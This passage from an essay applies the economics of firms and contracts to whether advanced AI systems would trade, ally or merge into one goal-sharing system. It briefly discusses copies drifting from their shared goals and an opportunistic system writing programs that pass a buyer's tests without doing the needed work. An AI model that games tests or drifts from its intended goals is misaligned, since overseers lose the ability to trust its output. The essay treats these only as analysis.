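Changes in strength are particularly dangerous. Suppose an attack by A has a 50 per cent chance of success now but will have a 90 per cent chance next year. An attack today is worth 55, so A prefers to trade, but next year it will prefer to attack. A can promise not to, but it will have no reason to keep the promise. If B foresees this, it may refuse any trade that makes A stronger, even a profitable one, or attack while the odds are still even. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, another forum post, describes the same problem between countries. If the country about to build superintelligence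 could guarantee that it would share the benefits and not trample on others, its rivals would far prefer that to risking a nuclear war. Without a credible commitment, they have little reason to trust it. The post suggests that more common knowledge about AI capabilities would probably make war less likely, though it could also backfire.

### Which bargains the substitutes can support

Relational contracts, hostages and reputation all work only if a cheat still has something to lose. They are useful for trade because A and B expect to deal with each other again, and they can also support a hybrid such as a five-year alliance, as long as neither side expects the other to be shut down or become much stronger.

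Future business and reputation are much less useful for a goal merger, because A and B have neither to lose once they have given everything to C. They need to know what C will do before they hand over their assets. They can either inspect C themselves, which Dai thinks they need to do only once, while they are building it, or have a third party they both trust inspect it for them.

Transferring assets in instalments can make the handover safer. If A and B each transfer 1 per cent of their assets at a time and stop when the other stops, neither can get more than one instalment ahead of the other. If B stopped, the assets A had transferred would belong to C, which gives A's goal some weight, so A would lose less than if it had handed them to B. Once C is stronger than what remains of A and B, it can make both complete the transfer, so they have to find any mistake in C's goal before then.

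If A and B can inspect each other reliably, they can choose between trade and a merger according to cost. If they can only threaten to end future dealings, they will probably trade. If they can do neither, they can still exchange standard goods that are easy to check, but B will not write a program that only A can use. A may absorb B if it is much stronger, but if they are about equally strong, each will probably keep its distance and spend more on defence.

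Each could also produce for itself what it would otherwise buy. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, points out that AI systems could greatly reduce coordination costs by having copies of themselves take over much larger parts of the economy than companies own today. The copies would not need explicit utility functions. It would be enough, for example, that they all served the same person. A could therefore assign a thousand copies of itself to writing software. They would probably write it less well than B, but A would not need an agreement with B.

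## What integration costs and what limits an integrated system

If A can put a thousand copies of itself to work on software, it could put others to work on chip design or anything else it now buys. Unless something stopped it, A would keep copying itself and taking over partners until it had nobody left to trade with. Human firms stop growing long before that, although economists have found it surprisingly hard to explain why. Some of their explanations depend on the people in a firm having different aims, so they may not apply to a system whose parts share one goal. Others depend on distance, limited computation and knowledge held only locally, which would affect any large system.

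### The puzzle of selective intervention

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, asks why a large firm can't do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. Suppose firm A takes control of firm B, lets B run exactly as before, and steps in only when a change would benefit the two together. Williamson calls this policy *selective intervention*. The combined firm should never do worse than the separate ones, and should sometimes do better. The same would hold for the next acquisition, and so on until one firm ran the whole economy.

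To explain the limits on firm size, we need to identify something that a merger itself destroys, even when head office intends not to interfere. The economist Frank Knight's explanation was that uncertainty limits how much one person can manage. This is not enough, because joining two firms creates no new uncertainty, and head office can leave each decision with whoever made it before.

Williamson explains what limits integration through the incentives of a supplier who sells her business to a customer and stays on as its manager. To keep her as motivated as before, the buyer promises her the division's profits. But she no longer owns the machines, so she can raise those profits by running them hard and skipping maintenance. The buyer now controls the accounts, so it can shrink her profits by charging her division more overhead or paying less for what it supplies. Before the sale, she could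 have responded by taking her machines elsewhere. Firms usually avoid both abuses by paying managers a salary, but a salaried manager gains less from saving money.

A and B would have the same trouble under common control. Suppose B can spend 30 units of effort to find a saving worth 50, and A has promised that B may keep the saving as machine time for its experiments. If B thinks A will take the saving back with probability q, it expects to receive 50(1 − q), which covers its effort only if q is at most 0.4. A could be honest and still lose the saving because B doubts its promise. Williamson expects managers to have such doubts because an owner can hardly prove that the accounts have not been manipulated.

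Peter Klein (2010), a third economist named Klein, describes this in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?* as a failure of commitment, since senior managers cannot credibly promise to leave junior ones alone. He notes that not everyone accepts Williamson's argument or understands it the same way. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, calls the idea one of the most difficult in the theory of the firm.

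AI systems might be better at making this promise. A could hand the accounts to a program that both parties can inspect and neither can alter. A program that blocks harmful interference but permits the useful kind would be harder to write, because someone would have to define the difference in advance, and the definition would have gaps, as any contract does. If the program blocked all interference, A would lose the coordination that was its reason for taking control. A goal merger avoids this problem, because no part of C has profits of its own to protect.

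### Lobbying and meddling

Even a wise and honest head office attracts lobbying. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990), call the resulting losses *influence costs*. Employees spend time on winning favours instead of working, and they slant the information they pass up, which leads to bad decisions. The rules that firms adopt against lobbying also cause losses. A firm that promotes strictly by seniority gives nobody a reason to campaign for promotion, but it sometimes promotes the wrong person.

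Managers can't simply ignore the people who lobby them, because they often depend on those people for information. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the United States Congress, which has to ask the armed forces what they need. Congress knows that ambition and rivalry between the services affect the answers, but it can't work out by how much.

Milgrom and Roberts give an example from business. In 1980 Tenneco, then the largest American conglomerate, bought Houston Oil and Minerals and resolved to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had paid its key people large bonuses, but a Tenneco executive explained that the company had to apply one standard of pay to everyone. Within a year Houston had lost 34 per cent of its managers and 25 per cent of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that Tenneco's executives thought they could safely cut Houston's pay, or that employees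 elsewhere in the company envied it. They infer this from the outcome, and one failed acquisition is weak evidence, but it shows how a firm can sincerely plan to leave a subsidiary alone and then fail to do so.

If A controls B, A will have influence costs, because B can use any spare machine time it wins for its own experiments. B can't resign as Houston's staff did, but it can quietly do worse work. C should avoid these costs and the other agency costs that a goal merger removes.

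A shared goal does not prevent well-meant interference. Milgrom and Roberts note that managers may interfere because they think managing is what they are paid for, and Williamson observes that people repeatedly overestimate how much complexity they can handle. C might make the same mistake while trying to serve the agreed goal. On the other hand, C could close a failing part the same day, whereas Williamson argues that firms give a failing department second chances they would never give an outside supplier, partly out of regard for the dignity of the people in it.

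### Information lost between layers

Williamson used an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett to explain what limits the size of firms. In the 1930s, Bartlett had eighteen people copy a drawing of an owl in turn, each working from the previous person's version, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Information changes in a similar way as it passes through a firm. A manager can supervise only a few people, so a larger firm needs more layers of management, and each layer distorts the information further.

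Suppose each manager supervises ten others and each layer passes on 95 per cent of the important information. A firm with a million workers needs six layers, so about 74 per cent reaches the top. If an AI supervisor could handle a thousand subordinates, two layers would be enough and 90 per cent would reach the top. Computers can also copy a message exactly, so it would stay the same however many machines passed it on.

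But even a supervisor of exact copies can't read everything they write. If a million copies each write a thousand words a day, they produce a billion words. A supervisor that reads ten million words a day can read only 1% of them, so the rest has to reach it as summaries or not at all. Copies with the same goal would not slant their summaries, but they could still leave out a detail without knowing that another part of the system needed it.

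Williamson eventually gave up this explanation of firm size. A head office that intervenes selectively doesn't need most information to be passed up to it. For the same reason, summarising limits C only if C tries to run everything from the centre.

### Dai and Shah on workers that share a goal

Dai's June 2019 post about copies taking over larger parts of the economy started from economies of scale, such as a bigger producer's ability to spread its fixed costs over more output. Companies still stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Dai argued that most of this cost comes from differences in values, so AI workers with the same goal would avoid almost all of it.

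Differences in values also make trade less efficient, because buyers have a reason to hide what a product is worth to them. Suppose a program costs 2 to supply and is worth 10 to one buyer and 5 to another. A seller that must set a single price will charge 10 and earn 8, since charging 5 would earn only 6. The second buyer goes without, even though it values the program at 3 more than the cost of supplying it. The seller can't solve this by asking each buyer what the program is worth, because both would name a low figure. If all three shared a goal, the buyers would answer truthfully and both would get the program. Dai concluded that if efficiency were all that mattered, copies of one AI might as well control everything.

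Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that some costs have nothing to do with values. When he worked at large companies, he did not feel at odds with their aims, but their plans, if they had any, were too large and complicated to understand easily. Explaining such a plan to every worker might still be very expensive even if all of them wanted it to succeed.

Dai answered with what Hanson calls the "divisions" model. Each division operates like a separate company, and a chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them, so few workers need to know the whole plan. This is selective intervention, which Williamson thought impossible because managers and owners each protect their own profits, but Dai's workers have no such profits to protect.

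Dai's answer can be taken further. If A and B stay separate, A still has to explain to B which program it needs, and their messages still take time to travel. Distance and limited computation make coordination harder whether or not A and B merge. They are a reason to trade rather than merge only if an integrated system would have to communicate more than separate systems do, and an integrated system with divisions would not have to.

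Shah came to agree that differences in aims cause significantly larger costs than the problems he had raised. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai asked Hanson which other factors he had in mind but got no answer.

### Which limits are peculiar to people

Hadfield and Koh reach a similar view from the economics literature. They suggest that the obstacles to unlimited growth seem intrinsic to human firms but not to AI ones. People communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words, whereas AI agents can pass information to each other almost instantly. Most people also dislike work, so firms have to watch them, while developers could design an AI agent's rewards so that it never has an incentive to shirk. A firm of AI agents might also have extra reasons to expand. Its agents would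 generate training data as they worked, and the firm could copy any improvement to all of them. Skills learned in one industry might transfer to others. In one model they describe, the economy consolidates suddenly as organisational costs fall.

The claim about shirking is the weakest of these, because Hadfield and Koh themselves warn that nobody can be sure what a trained AI agent is optimising. A would face the same problem if it trained new subordinates. A could avoid this by using exact copies of itself, but the copies would lack B's talent for software.

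Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes how such a firm might work. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central system would send out specialised copies, absorb what they learned, and spend perhaps $100 billion a year on computation to plan strategy. Patel expects no conflict of aims among the AI workers, but worse conflict between them and the human shareholders, who would understand very little of what the firm was doing. He is only 25 per cent sure that this picture is roughly right.

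Even so, the essay does not conclude that one firm would take over the economy. Drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, it argues that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses now provide. A firm that grows too large may keep improving by its own measures while doing worse in reality.

### Judging performance without a market

Shah had raised a related objection to the divisions model. The success or failure of separate companies shows which of them do a job well, but the divisions of one company survive or fail together. He guessed the effect was small. Dai replied that each division could keep its own accounts, and the company could close any division whose losses outweighed its benefits to the others, though he admitted those benefits might be hard to judge. Shah had assumed, without being sure, that each division would become a monopoly in its field,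 so closing one would leave no replacement.

Suppose C has a division that writes software at a cost of 12 units a month. If an independent system offers the same software for 9, C knows it is paying too much. Once C has merged with every independent system, nobody makes such offers, and C has to estimate what the software should cost. Klein's preferred explanation for the limits of firms is similar. It comes from the economist Ludwig von Mises, who argued that planners cannot tell which uses of machines and materials are worthwhile if no market sets prices for them.

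C could create some competition by giving two divisions the same job, but some work would then be done twice. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, considers this choice within a single AI system. Chai argues that the parts of a system should compete for resources because no central controller can compute in advance the opportunity cost of each use. But competition also takes computation, and if every artificial neuron had to compete with every other, little capacity would be left for useful work. Chai therefore applies Coase's rule to the number of competing parts. The argument is conceptual, and a system much more capable than today's might estimate opportunity costs well enough without competition.

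Local knowledge and the lack of outside prices are therefore the most plausible limits on a system whose parts agree. They probably become serious only when the system is very large, because a smaller one can still compare itself with its neighbours.

### Goals that do not average well

A and B also have to agree to merge. In September 2008 Dai described two rational systems that would refuse to merge in the way he had proposed that July. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and otherwise gets nothing. At most one can succeed, and both would fail if, for example, they fought a ruinous war or took half the universe each.

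Suppose a united effort would have a 90 per cent chance of reaching the paperclip target, or an 80 per cent chance of reaching the staple target. (These figures are invented, as is the 30 per cent chance for each side in a war.) The merged system, C, puts weight w on paperclips and 1 − w on staples. If it pursues paperclips with probability q and staples otherwise, it expects

U_C = q × 0.9w + (1 − q) × 0.8(1 − w)

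This is linear in q, so C does best by always making paperclips if w is above about 0.47 and always making staples if w is below that.

| Arrangement | Chance of success for the paperclip system | Chance of success for the staple system |
|---|---|---|
| War | 30% | 30% |
| Half the universe each | 0% | 0% |
| Merger with w above 0.47 | 90% | 0% |
| Merger with w below 0.47 | 0% | 80% |
| Fair coin toss, then a united effort | 45% | 40% |

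Both systems prefer the coin toss to war. But whatever weight they choose, C will never strictly prefer tossing a coin to pursuing the better option. At the exact weight where the two options tie, C is indifferent to the toss, and the slightest new evidence about its chances would break the tie. The system that expects to lose will therefore refuse the merger. Dai concluded that the two might agree to build only a system that is irrational under standard decision theory.

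The same difficulty arises with goals that can be partly achieved. Suppose each machine hour adds one unit either to A's goal or to B's. If C puts a weight of 0.51 on A's goal, it spends every hour on that goal and none on B's. A and B could instead divide the hours in advance and forbid C to move them, but C would then have two separate budgets, which is a lot like A and B staying separate.

### Drawing the weights at random

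A and B could choose the weights at random before they build C. In Dai's example, the two systems toss a coin and give the winner's goal a weight of 1. Each side has a fair chance before the toss, and C is then an ordinary maximiser with a single goal. A and B would bargain over the odds of the toss instead of the weights. If they wanted equal chances of success, the paperclip system would need a 47 per cent chance of winning the toss, and each system would have about a 42 per cent chance of success.

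To toss fairly, each side can seal a secret number, then they open both and check whether the sum is odd or even. The result is fair as long as one of them chose at random. But the loser has good reason to back out afterwards and fight, like the country that loses the die roll. To prevent this, both sides have to put their assets out of reach before the toss, perhaps with a simple arbiter. The arbiter must then carry out the toss even if a maximiser with the combined goal would see no point in it, so the supposedly irrational system still exists briefly.

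A lottery over goals also doesn't help two systems that disagree about facts. In Dai's other example, two systems find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each attempt costs $1, which either system could instead spend on something worth 2 units of utility, and each values the contents at 3. Each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination because they had different prior beliefs. Separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from an attempt, which is more than 2, so both will try. A merged system that averages their beliefs gives each combination a 45 per cent chance. It expects 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so it leaves the safe alone. Both systems foresee this and refuse to merge.

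Neither system thinks the merged system had the better policy, because each believes that the other is the one wasting its dollar. An outsider might disagree, since at most one combination opens the safe and the two attempts together cost 4 units to gain at most 3. In this case the two systems could postpone the merger until both had tried the lock. Postponing is harder when a disagreement will take decades to settle, such as one about which line of research will succeed. Capable systems with the same evidence may disagree less often than people do, but Dai's example requires only a difference in prior beliefs, which shared evidence might not remove.

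### Bargaining over the weights

A and B still have to agree on the weights, or on the odds of a lottery. In the cluster example, a costless merger would produce 16 units more than A and B produce when A owns the machines. Milgrom and Roberts describe a simple bargaining game, first studied by John Nash, that fits this situation. Each side demands an amount. If the two demands total no more than 16, each side gets what it demanded, and otherwise neither gets anything. If both demand all 16, neither can gain by demanding less on its own, so two perfectly rational systems could remain stuck and lose the whole gain.

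People who have to divide ten dollars usually avoid haggling by splitting the money equally. Milgrom and Roberts report that people haggle more when what they are dividing is complicated and no division is obvious. Goal weights are complicated in this way. A could argue for weights proportional to hardware and B for weights proportional to skill, and "equal" weights mean little until they agree on the units.

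Competition nearly eliminates the waste from bargaining. If two systems could each replace B, they would underbid each other, and A would reach a deal and keep almost all of the gain. But A would then have much less reason to merge, because it could trade with either system with little waste. Bargaining is therefore likely to be most wasteful between partners that cannot find replacements for each other, and these partners also have the most to gain from a merger.

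Private information makes agreement harder still. B might claim that it could do nearly as well alone, and A can't easily check. Milgrom and Roberts cite a result by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983) that no bargaining procedure can avoid all such losses when the parties are unsure whether a deal would benefit them both. Trading partners have this problem too, but they lose only one sale if they fail to agree. A and B would settle the weights only once, for everything they own, so each would have good reason to hold out longer.

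### Copies that drift apart

Dai's argument depends on copies of an AI keeping the same goal while doing different jobs. He compares them with whole brain emulations, hypothetical software copies of human brains. An employer that gave each task to the most suitable emulated person would end up with workers who had different values. Dai thinks copies of one AI could each specialise and probably keep their shared goal.

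In the insecure-code experiment, training a model on one narrow task also changed its behaviour in unrelated conversations. If C trains one copy to write software and another to trade, the training may likewise change what the copies want as well as what they can do. The risk grows with the number of copies. If each copy independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of drifting from C's goals in a given month, the chance that at least one of a thousand copies will drift that month is 63 per cent.

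C could replace every copy each month with a fresh one from its archive, but the new copies would lack anything the old ones had learned on the job but not written down. C could also test its copies regularly, which would require some of the monitoring that a shared goal was supposed to make unnecessary. The central system in Patel's essay absorbs what all its copies learn, which might keep them alike but might also spread one copy's altered goal to all the others.

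If C assembled itself from different specialists instead of from copies, their aims could conflict from the start. Shah pointed out that an economy of separate AI services, each built for one task, would have such conflicts. Dai agreed, and took this as a reason to expect a single system with one goal to outcompete the services.

### Errors that all copies share

A drawback of keeping the copies identical is that they make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer approves 10 per cent of faulty programs. If three reviewers err independently and the majority decides, 2.8 per cent of faulty programs get through. If the reviewers are identical copies that always err together, the figure stays at 10 per cent, and the second and third reviews are wasted. An attacker who found an input that fooled one copy could use it to fool all of them.

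Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors do not cancel out across an economy. They mention the Flash Crash of 2010, when about $1 trillion vanished from financial markets within 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. The trading programs belonged to many different firms, so separate ownership does not guarantee independent errors. Hadfield and Koh also expect different firms to use copies of the same AI agents. If A and B descend from one model, or learned from much the same data, they may already share many errors and would lose little variety by merging.

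C could protect itself by training some reviewers differently from the rest, but the more they differ, the harder it is to be sure they still share its goal. C might accept that risk and give them only the power to reject a program. A reviewer whose goal had drifted could then delay C's work but not redirect it.

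## Whether cheap communication favours integration or trade

The copies inside C have to exchange messages, and so do A and B if they stay separate. AI systems can send messages far faster and more cheaply than people can, which lowers the cost of both arrangements. Whether this favours integration or trade depends on which cost falls further.

In 1937 Coase wrote that the telephone and the telegraph tend to make firms larger, because they make it cheaper to organise work in several places. The head of a company in London can ring a factory in Leeds instead of travelling there. But he added in a footnote that most inventions also change the cost of using the market. The same person can ring ten suppliers and compare their prices. If the telephone lowers the cost of using the market more than the cost of organising work within the firm, it will make firms smaller.

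### Free messages on the cost curves

In the earlier example, trade cost 2 + 3k, a hybrid 5 + 1.5k and integration 10 + 0.5k, where k is asset specificity. Suppose communication accounts for 2 units of the fixed cost of trade and 3 units of the hybrid's, since allies consult each other more often than strangers do. If messages become free, the costs fall to

M = 3k

X = 2 + 1.5k

The effect on integration depends on how much of its fixed cost of 10 also came from communication. The table compares savings of 2 and 7 units.

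| | Before | Integration saves 2 | Integration saves 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of integration (H) | 10 + 0.5k | 8 + 0.5k | 3 + 0.5k |
| Trade is cheapest | k below 2 | k below 1.33 | k below 1.2 |
| Hybrid is cheapest | k from 2 to 5 | k from 1.33 to 6 | Never |
| Integration is cheapest | k above 5 | k above 6 | k above 1.2 |

With the smaller saving, A and B would use both integration and arm's-length trade less often than before. Alliances would replace some of each, because they save the most. With the larger saving, alliances would disappear, and A and B would integrate unless their assets were fairly standard.

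If free messages save integration h, and the hybrid is still cheapest over some range, integration becomes cheapest at k = 8 − h. The threshold was 5 before, so free messages favour integration only if h is more than 3, the amount the hybrid saves, even if integration saves more than trade does. Once h reaches about 6.7, the hybrid is no longer cheapest at any k, and the choice is between integration and trade.

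These savings all reduce the fixed costs and leave the slopes unchanged. If free messages also reduced the slope of M from 3 to 2, trade would be cheapest up to k = 2 in the last column, instead of 1.2. The result therefore depends on whether cheap communication also lowers the cost of depending on a partner.

### Why free messages do not remove opportunism

Part of the slope comes from the time partners spend renegotiating, which faster messages would reduce. The rest comes from the risk that one partner will exploit the other. In the hold-up game, A and B could already talk for free, and both knew what the program would cost B and what it would be worth to A. B still refused to write it because nothing bound A to a price, and more or faster promises from A would not have changed that decision.

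Messages can also be false. If B reports that it has tested a program thoroughly, A has to trust the report or repeat the tests. Effortless communication reduces neither the risk of trusting the report nor the work of repeating the tests.

Easy communication does help spread reputations. In the earlier example, B gained 40 by cheating and lost 10 per period from each partner that stopped dealing with it. If A and two others stopped, B stayed honest as long as its discount factor was at least 0.57. If the news reached ten others instead of two, the threshold would fall to 40 ÷ 150, or about 0.27. But A's competitors could spread false accusations just as easily, so listeners would still need a way to check them.

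In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) describe a similar problem in today's market for AI products. A general-purpose agent can now pass parts of a customer's request to specialist programs. Open standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, make these specialists easy to reach. But the company that runs the agent can build its own version of a specialist's product or direct customers to a rival. It can also observe which tools customers use and where they fail. They conclude that "the interface is portable; the economic position may not be." They mention the plugins that companies such as Wolfram used in 2023 to offer their software in OpenAI's products, which OpenAI later discontinued.

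None of this requires deceit. Hydari and Muzaffar make an argument about strategy and do not measure how often this happens. Still, B would be in the specialist's position if it could reach its customers only through A. An open protocol would let B connect to A in seconds, but it would not stop A from studying B's work and replacing it.

### The telegraph's two effects

We can compare Coase's remark with the history of the telegraph. Yates (1986), in *The Telegraph's Effect on Nineteenth Century Markets and Firms*, examines the United States, where the first line opened in 1844. Until then, news travelled only as fast as people did, and in 1830 the journey to New Orleans usually took about two weeks. By 1851 telegraph wires connected the whole country east of the Mississippi.

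Some industries used the telegraph to trade, and others used it to run larger firms. It helped create national commodity exchanges and turned the New York Stock Exchange into a national market. The meatpackers Swift and Armour shipped meat from slaughterhouses in the Midwest to their own distributors in the East, and they needed the telegraph to coordinate shipments so the meat didn't spoil.

Yates explains the difference by asset specificity and by how much information a buyer needs about the product. Many buyers can use the same wheat, and a short standard description is enough to specify it. A complex machine tool may suit only one customer and take many pages to describe. Wheat is therefore easier to trade, while a firm is more likely to make the machine tool itself.

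The telegraph also had an effect indirectly, because together with the railways it gave manufacturers access to a national market, which made mass production worthwhile. Some of the large manufacturers this created took over distribution because independent agents could not handle the volume or lacked equipment such as refrigerated wagons. The larger market also had more suppliers to compare, so searching it took more work.

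Yates judges that the influences favouring firms were stronger overall. The share of activity that firms coordinated internally rose, even though markets handled more transactions than ever. Her explanation fits the cases well, but railways and new machinery spread in the same decades, so we cannot isolate the telegraph's effect. The history still suggests that cheap messages could favour integration indirectly. If A could sell to the whole world, it might be able to justify making things it would otherwise buy.

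### The forecast of more markets

In the same year, Yates and two colleagues predicted that computers would have the opposite effect, a general shift from decisions inside firms towards markets (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1986, *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies*). The full article followed in 1987.

They argue that markets usually have lower production costs, because one supplier can serve many buyers, but higher coordination costs, because buyers must compare suppliers and guard against dishonest ones. Information technology lowers coordination costs everywhere, which makes the market's main disadvantage less important.

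Suppose a component costs 20 to produce if A buys it and 24 if A makes it. Arranging the purchase costs another 10, while coordinating A's own production costs another 5. Making the component is cheaper, at 29 against 30. If computers halve both coordination costs, making it costs 26.5 and buying it costs 25, so A buys it.

The result depends on the two coordination costs falling in similar proportion. If internal coordination became free and the cost of arranging a purchase fell only by half, making the component would cost 24 and buying it 25. Malone and colleagues expected large savings in markets because computers would make it cheaper to customise products and exchange complicated descriptions. They still expected firms to coordinate internally where products remained highly customised and hard to describe.

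Their main example was airline bookings. Computerised reservation systems raised travel agents' share of bookings from 35 to 70 per cent. United Airlines built a system that sold only its own flights, and American Airlines answered with one that included every airline but listed American's flights first. Competitors and the regulator eventually made both airlines remove the bias. Malone and colleagues expected the same to happen in other industries, but A and B have no regulator, so they could rely only on competition to remove any bias.

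### What happened when firms bought computers

The first evidence supported the forecast. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 1994) compared investment in information technology with four measures of firm size across American industries from 1976 to 1989. Average firm size fell after industries invested in the technology, with the largest fall two to three years later. But industry averages cannot show whether the firms that bought the computers were the ones that shrank. A firm may also employ fewer people because machines have replaced them, even if it buys no more from outsiders.

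Hitt (1999) came closer to testing the make-or-buy decision. According to the evidence review in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, 2023), Hitt studied 549 large public firms and found that greater use of information technology substantially reduced vertical integration, meaning that the firms made less for themselves and bought more.

Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang found a different pattern in more recent American census data. Firms that used more information technology had more employees and higher sales, and their industries were more concentrated. To test whether technology caused firms to grow, they compared changes over long periods and used the share of workers in sedentary jobs to predict investment in computers independently of a firm's success. Both methods suggested that technology was a cause, although firms with many desk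 workers may differ in other ways that affect their growth.

Another version of *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, which describes a panel of about 5,000 firms, reports smaller and more ambiguous effects on employment than on sales. It explains the pattern with a model in which a firm copies the routines of its best site to all the others. The pharmacy chain CVS did something like this in 2002. It found that a fault in how it handled prescriptions was driving customers away, designed a digital solution, and introduced it in 4,000 pharmacies.

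Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the later results may differ because companies adopted software that shares information throughout the firm, and because firms needed years to reorganise their work around computers. But the older and newer studies also measured different things. A firm can grow without taking over its suppliers. CVS, for example, can open more pharmacies while still buying everything it sells. The recent evidence is therefore more relevant to A copying itself than to A integrating B.

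Studies that separate the functions of a technology are more informative about A and B. *Make versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003) examines the spread of on-board computers in American trucks. Functions that helped to monitor drivers encouraged companies to carry goods in their own trucks, while functions that helped to assign trucks to jobs encouraged them to hire outside carriers. Cheap communication may therefore favour common control if it mainly helps A to supervise B, but trade if it mainly helps A to match jobs with suppliers.

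Bloom and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, found that workers and plant managers had more freedom to make decisions where technology gave them better information, and less where it improved communication. This suggests that cheap communication can increase central control, though the result concerns who makes decisions inside a firm, not where the firm's boundary lies.

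### AI agents as buyers and sellers

AI agents have revived the argument for more markets. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) consider agents that search, negotiate and buy for people and companies. Much of the cost of using a market is human labour, which an AI agent could replace at very low cost, for example by asking many suppliers for quotes at once and monitoring the job afterwards.

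Shahidi and colleagues expect large shifts in what firms make and what they buy. Their reasons mostly concern lower costs of using markets, which point towards more buying, though an agent that can monitor a supplier can also monitor a department within the firm. They also warn that agents could flood markets with messages and make prices harder to compare. If bids are free to send, every buyer may receive thousands, and sorting them would add a new transaction cost.

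Hadfield and Koh also point out that it can be hard to tell an agent what to look for. A home seller wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to explain, but a buyer may care about the commute, schools, noise, layout and dozens of other things. They describe a model by Liang (2025) in which an AI copy of a person searches through an unlimited number of possible partners but represents the person slightly inaccurately. When enough characteristics matter, the person does better by meeting just two candidates directly.

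A could easily describe an order for standard machine time. Describing a program that has to work with the peculiarities of its data centre would be much harder, and access to a million software suppliers would not help much if A's description were wrong. Yates's distinction between wheat and machine tools therefore still applies when search is free.

Shahidi and colleagues explicitly exclude superintelligent AI from their analysis and focus mainly on agents that act for someone else. A and B act for themselves, so neither has to explain its whole goal to an agent before it can trade, but each has more reason to exploit the other.

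Klein and Wieczorek make a more precise case for markets. They argue that a shared protocol reduces the number of connections, but that covers only part of the cost, because a buyer must also check the work. They conclude that a market of small specialists will be stable only if the cost of checking a job grows more slowly than the number of suppliers involved.

For example, if the cost of checking grows with the square root of the number of suppliers, a job with 16 suppliers costs four times as much to check as a job with one. If the buyer has to check how each supplier's work fits with every other's, it has 120 pairs to examine. Klein and Wieczorek hope that buyers can keep the cost down by reusing tests across jobs. This may work with honest suppliers, but an opportunistic B could learn which tests A uses and write programs that pass them without doing what A needs, so A would have to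 keep inventing new tests.

Their other argument for trade is that knowledge goes out of date. Suppose it costs 100 units a year to keep a system's tax advice current. A company that does this itself pays the full 100, while a specialist with 50 customers can charge each little more than 2. The faster the rules change, the more each company saves by buying. This argument would probably still hold if communication were free, although a very large integrated system could also spread the cost over many uses.

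Klein and Wieczorek accept that AI can also make large organisations cheaper to run. But they expect the savings in markets to matter more in fields where knowledge changes quickly, because large organisations adapt slowly and no central planner can process all the relevant information. They expect capital-intensive industries to consolidate instead, and AI systems that depend on large data centres may be in that position.

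### How integration could spread suddenly

*Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2023) tries to explain how internet companies grew into conglomerates by buying other firms. In its model, firms own scarce capabilities that can be useful in several markets. A firm can merge with another, split up, or acquire an unowned capability. An industry is stable when none of these moves would be profitable, and the model gives upper and lower bounds for the size of the largest firm.

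This model underlies Hadfield and Koh's suggestion that an economy of AI agents could consolidate suddenly from many specialised firms into a few large ones that operate in many industries. The shift comes as AI makes it cheaper for one firm to maintain many capabilities and as different markets begin to value the same capabilities.

A simpler example, not taken from the paper, shows how a gradual fall in the cost of merging can have a sudden effect. In a very large population of AI systems, profitable mergers are scattered at random among pairs, and more of them become profitable as the cost falls. If A would gain by merging with B, and B with D, all three end up together. When each system has an average of 0.5 profitable partners, a typical system ends up in a group of about two. At an average of 0.9, the typical group has about ten members. At 1.5, a single group contains about 58 per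 cent of all the systems, and at 2 it contains about 80 per cent.

This example assumes that a group never becomes harder to run as it grows. Coase's firms stopped growing precisely because they did. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, examine what happens when AI weakens that limit. They distinguish competence, which is how good workers are at their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. In their main example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

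m = 1.75 ÷ (1 − y) − 1

where y measures the workers' average coordination.

| Coordination (y) | Best size of firm (m) |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.97 | About 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The formula for the best firm size does not include competence. If every worker became twice as good at every task, output would double at every size, but the best size would stay the same. Better coordination makes larger firms more productive, and above y = 1 each additional worker raises average output per worker. One giant AI firm then takes over if the market is large enough. In a smaller market, demand runs out before the firm can gain much from its size, and smaller firms survive, including some with human workers.

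Imas and colleagues present these results as scenarios rather than forecasts, and they think that present AI agents still coordinate poorly. They use "coordination" to include a better understanding of norms and fewer conflicts of interest, as well as communication. When they explain why AI firms might escape the human limit, they note that copies of a model share the same network, can pass on everything they are working on, and pursue the same objective. Easier communication alone would not give agents a shared network or a shared objective.

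The model also leaves out A and B's alternative, which is to trade. Its agents can combine their skills only by joining the same firm, because firms sell only to consumers. The model can therefore show how large an AI firm would become, but not whether it would do better than a network of traders whose costs had also fallen. The three works that favour integration are also not fully independent of one another, since Andrew Koh is an author of all three.

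### The assumption on which they differ

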